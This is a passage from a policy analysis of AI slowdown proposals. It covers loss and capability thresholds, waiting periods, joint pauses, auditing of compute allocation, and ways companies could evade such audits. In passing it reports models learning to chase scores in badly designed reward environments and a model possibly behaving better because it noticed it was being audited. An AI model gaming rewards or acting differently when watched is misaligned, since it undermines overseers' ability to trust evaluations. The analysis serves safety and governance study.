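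Kaplan also objects that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. They could, for example, change how the learning rate falls near the end of training or add other training goals without weakening the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it, and an auditor would be more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

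The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe, because companies would turn to smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

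Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it noticed the audit. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretraining also gives people less to monitor, because as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. He expects stronger monitoring models to make up for some of this.

Setting one number for every company would also be hard. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.75 each, and another splits it into 1,250 tokens with a loss of 0.6 each, both have predicted the passage equally well, with a total loss of 750, but the second appears 20% better when measured per token. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove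 this difference, but evaluators would need to know that no company had trained on the text.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little test text. He still considers loss highly useful for tracking one company's models over time.

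Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI accelerates research. This would cover more of the ways a model can become dangerous, but a company would still need to decide in advance what happens when only some of the measures reach their thresholds. If any one measure could trigger a pause, GPT-4.5 might have triggered one through its loss and o3 through its index score. If all of them had to reach their thresholds, the company could avoid a pause by manipulating only one.

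### How long it takes to notice

Anthropic's index used to rise by about 1.25 points a month. If the pace doubled overnight, scores would rise above the old trend by another 1.25 points each month. But a single model, Mythos Preview, scored almost six points above the trend, and a doubled pace would take nearly five months to produce a gap that large. By then the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in almost ten months.

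The delay is worse if research keeps accelerating. If the progress multiplier rises by 0.1 every month and evaluators calculate it from the past year of data, their figure is roughly the multiplier of six months ago. When they report a multiplier of 2, the company is already progressing at about 2.6 times the old rate.

Reviewing and publishing the evidence adds more time. Anthropic's August report came out a month after its cut-off date of 15 July, and METR's review followed on 5 November, almost four months after the cut-off. With a similar delay, the multiplier in the example would be about 3 by the time the public learned that it had reached 2.

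At a multiplier of 3, the developer in the previous section's example would already break its promise.

To stop when the true multiplier is 2, the company in this example would have to act when the past year's data gave an estimate of about 1.4. At that level it could easily mistake ordinary variation between models for an acceleration, or an acceleration for ordinary variation.

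## How waiting periods and joint slowdowns change the cost

A developer that slows down a little after every new model doesn't have to detect when research becomes too fast. In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a rule like this called a waiting period, a fixed delay between finishing a model and using it for research on later ones. The delay weakens the feedback loop behind premise 2 (better models speed up research more). A joint slowdown targets premise 5 instead, because rivals stop or slow down along with the leader.

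### Fourteen days, or ninety

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company may lengthen the wait. Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend that period. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement while leaving companies free to use AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data.

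Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each model generation and can't start the next until it is allowed to use the last one. Without a wait, it builds about 4.1 generations a year. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days, which cuts the rate to 3.5 a year. The table also shows two faster companies.

| Days to build a model | Generations a year with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
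|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The same waiting period eliminates a larger share of AI model generations when research is faster. The AI Futures Project considers this a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will dramatically speed up research should expect the rule to have little effect.

### Why older models weaken the rule

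In practice, research continues during the wait. A company that finishes a model every 90 days could keep to that schedule under a 90-day wait, but it would develop each new model with the help of older AI than it would use without the wait.

In the earlier example based on Cotra's model, the researcher speed-up had to double every three months to keep progress at twice the old rate. If a company's research models are 14 days older than they would otherwise be, its speed-up is about 10% lower and, with half the weight on labour, its algorithmic research is about 5% slower. Over a month, it would lose progress equal to about 0.09 months at the old rate. It would lose 0.34 months with a 60-day wait, 0.48 with a 90-day wait, and 2 if it stopped completely. These initial losses shrink somewhat later, because slower research also uses up the easy ideas more slowly.

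A developer therefore has much less reason to break a promise to wait than a promise to pause, but waiting also gives it less time. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because each AI system arrives a little later, which slows research on its successors. A 60-day wait added only about four months. Amodei (2026) had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

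Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives similar figures for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These figures don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's, because both used the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might avoid most of the delay.

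If one company waits alone, these delays shorten its lead. With a 14-day wait, a leader three months ahead of a rival on the same curve would lose about 40% of that lead by the time it reached superintelligence. With a 60-day wait, it would lose the whole lead and fall behind. That gives a company a strong reason to ask for a law before it accepts the longer wait.

### Whether 14 days is worth having

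The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that people lose control of AI six generations of Claude after full recursive self-improvement begins. If no research happens during the waits, six 14-day waits delay that loss of control by 84 days. In the takeoff model, where research continues during the waits, the delay is less than half as long.

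Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step". Lifland considers them "non-negligible" and useful practice, but thinks 60 to 90 days is too short. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that companies do research only with models at least nine months old. The larger disagreement is about whether a company should slow down alone. Häggström believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. Amodei believes stopping would let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, and that Anthropic can help more by staying at the frontier and setting an example.

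Dwarkesh Patel wants the waiting period to start only when a company releases the model to the public. AdamYedidia (2026) summarises the reasoning in *Dwarkesh on public model release*: a company that can't trust a model with customers certainly shouldn't trust it to build its successor. This rule would weaken premise 4, that rivals don't share the gain, because rivals could buy the model at least as early as its developer could use it for research. It could also slow Anthropic considerably at the moment, because the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Under Patel's rule, it couldn't use those models for research either.

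### The calls of 2026 for a joint slowdown

On 4 June, Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It said it would spend the following months discussing the idea with governments, researchers and other AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that there were no agreed thresholds, no way to confirm that rivals had stopped, and no body with the standing to call a pause. Scientific American quoted a prediction that "Elon Musk would never slow down".

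The employees' letter on pacing followed in late July. Reece (2026) quotes its argument that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". In the letter, the employees didn't ask any company to stop.

A week later, the AI Futures Project proposed starting with American law. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. After that, companies might have to devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and at least 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The nine-month rule is an alternative to these minimums. The group's preferred system would eventually limit risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The group considers this the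 best option in principle but the hardest to run well.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI was also calling for voluntary slowdowns.

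Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei, so the June prediction about Musk was wrong, at least about what he would say. By the end of November, the White House had used an accord on superintelligence to endorse steps similar to embedded evaluators. It had also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither measure limits the speed of AI development.

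### What a month costs when rivals stop too

Suppose a leader has one American rival a month behind and another three months behind, all on the same curve, and that Chinese developers need about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates. The leader can pause until the nearest developer outside the agreement catches up.

| Who pauses with the leader | First outsider to catch up | Time until it does |
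|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The rival one month behind | 1 month |
| The nearest rival | The rival three months behind | 3 months |
| All American companies | Chinese developers | About a year |
| Everyone | None | No limit |

Persuading a single close rival to join would triple the time available. Partial cooperation would also help. If every rival ran at half speed while the leader stopped, each month of the pause would shorten the leader's lead by half a month.

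If every developer stops, the leader gives up as much progress as if it had stopped alone. But a leader that cares only about its position relative to the others loses nothing, however fast research was going when the pause began.

The temptation to cheat increases as more companies join a pause. If a rival three months behind the leader secretly kept working through a three-month pause, it would catch up, whereas without the agreement it would have stayed three months behind. Each company therefore needs a way to check that the others have stopped, and the check won't be much use unless it works within weeks.

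### A rival outside the agreement

In most American proposals, the outsider of concern is China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only roughly 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability, because research can't be divided up perfectly. If that is right, an American company that used up three months of its lead could regain them in a little over three months at full speed.

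If American companies had moved 1.9 times as fast at every level since 2023, their lead would have grown by almost a month every month, but Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months. Either the advantage in computing power is too recent to have widened the lead, or Chinese companies have made up the difference by copying. Parrack warns that the lead can't be relied on while China could steal model weights or train on the outputs of American models. A slowdown would give companies time to improve their security, so it might protect more of the lead than it used up.

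Amodei's answer to the problem of China includes three export-control bills, which Mowshowitz supports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it.

Lifland doubts that a slowdown by one country would last long enough to make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years, and the American lead is much shorter. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

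### Checking a slowdown by counting compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for companies to prove that they have slowed down. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording its chip-hours, the type of chip, the person or account responsible, and the code or model involved. It would convert usage on different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs into categories, including service to customers, research that makes models more capable, and other research. Research that improves both capabilities and safety would count as capability research.

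About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them against the logs. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company at full speed uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. After a slowdown, it uses 19% for capability research and 51% to serve customers, so it still earns money from its chips.

The company would also describe about 30 of its other research projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 5% of the compute in that category went to capability research, and a reader could recognise any such project from its description, a sample of 30 would miss them all about 21% of the time. Four reports in a row would do so only about 0.2% of the time. A company could defeat this check by hiding the work on another company's chips or by describing it misleadingly, so Dean and Larsen want companies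 to state that they are doing neither, in documents that carry penalties for lying.

They concede that the basic scheme isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown when a company has a lot to gain by cheating. They claim that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research could be using 21%, two-fifths more than it reported.

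An error of that size could also hide a training run. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100 chips, 6% is 60,000 chips. At the efficiency assumed earlier, those chips could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 48 days. That is more computation than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

The check would still make large violations hard to hide. Other rules also depend on it, since a company could break a waiting period by running its new model on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on research, including a delay to internal use of models, needs this kind of accounting.

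### Limiting compute or delaying models

With this accounting in place, a government could limit the share of compute that goes to capability research. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, three times the delay Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day wait. Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

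A cap on AI R&D compute slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period has most of its effect once new models are speeding up research a lot. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps but would ideally combine the two.

The choice also depends on what has sped up research so far. METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that as AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute for experiments too. Accounting for that extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half and makes limits on research compute look more effective. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and it could be checked against the company's own records.

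A leading developer could also get more compute for safety research by taking it from customers, giving up revenue instead of capability progress. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well improves either result by less than one percentage point. But Gan's model limits how long any capability may be delayed, so it can't show what a slowdown of several years would achieve. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and the benefit depends on safety research working about as well as Gan assumes.

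### Objections to slowing down together

Many critics doubt that companies and governments could make a joint slowdown work. Antitrust law may forbid companies from agreeing to one, and Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what "pacing" would mean in practice. Leicht considers halting progress and then resuming from a worse position a blunder, but he is more open to controlling the speed. He expects governments to try this soon anyway, once the pace of progress or a string of incidents alarms them, and to use a flawed method if they have no well-designed one by then.

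In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that outside evaluators could hold companies to their word. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. He expects that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and a fraction of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks supervisors inside banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this objection by calling for a law that would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block dangerous training, but he doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators.

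Karpf also objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A complete freeze would indeed suit the leader, because it would keep its lead and, if the chips moved from research to customers, its better model would probably win it the most business. A ceiling on capability would shrink the lead, because followers could continue until they reached it. A rival three months behind a leader at the ceiling would catch up in three months, just as if the leader had paused alone. OpenAI's proposed common limits on pretraining loss would work this way. Anthropic's own waiting period also slightly reduces its lead for as long as nobody else adopts one.

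The newest objection is that unmonitored chips might already be enough to build dangerous AI. backslashN argued this after Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement would make AI research public, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every group of chips large enough to use that research. According to one reply to backslashN, secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

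Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that the training run Anthropic has put off until January will take about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 15 times the disclosed figure. A project of that size would occupy more than 400,000 H100s for 100 days, so inspectors would have a better chance of noticing it. But if training efficiency doubles every four and a half months, a secret project could match the result with 10<sup>26</sup> operations about a year and a half later. An agreement that relied on finding large groups of chips would have to keep lowering its threshold, or slow the spread of better methods as well.
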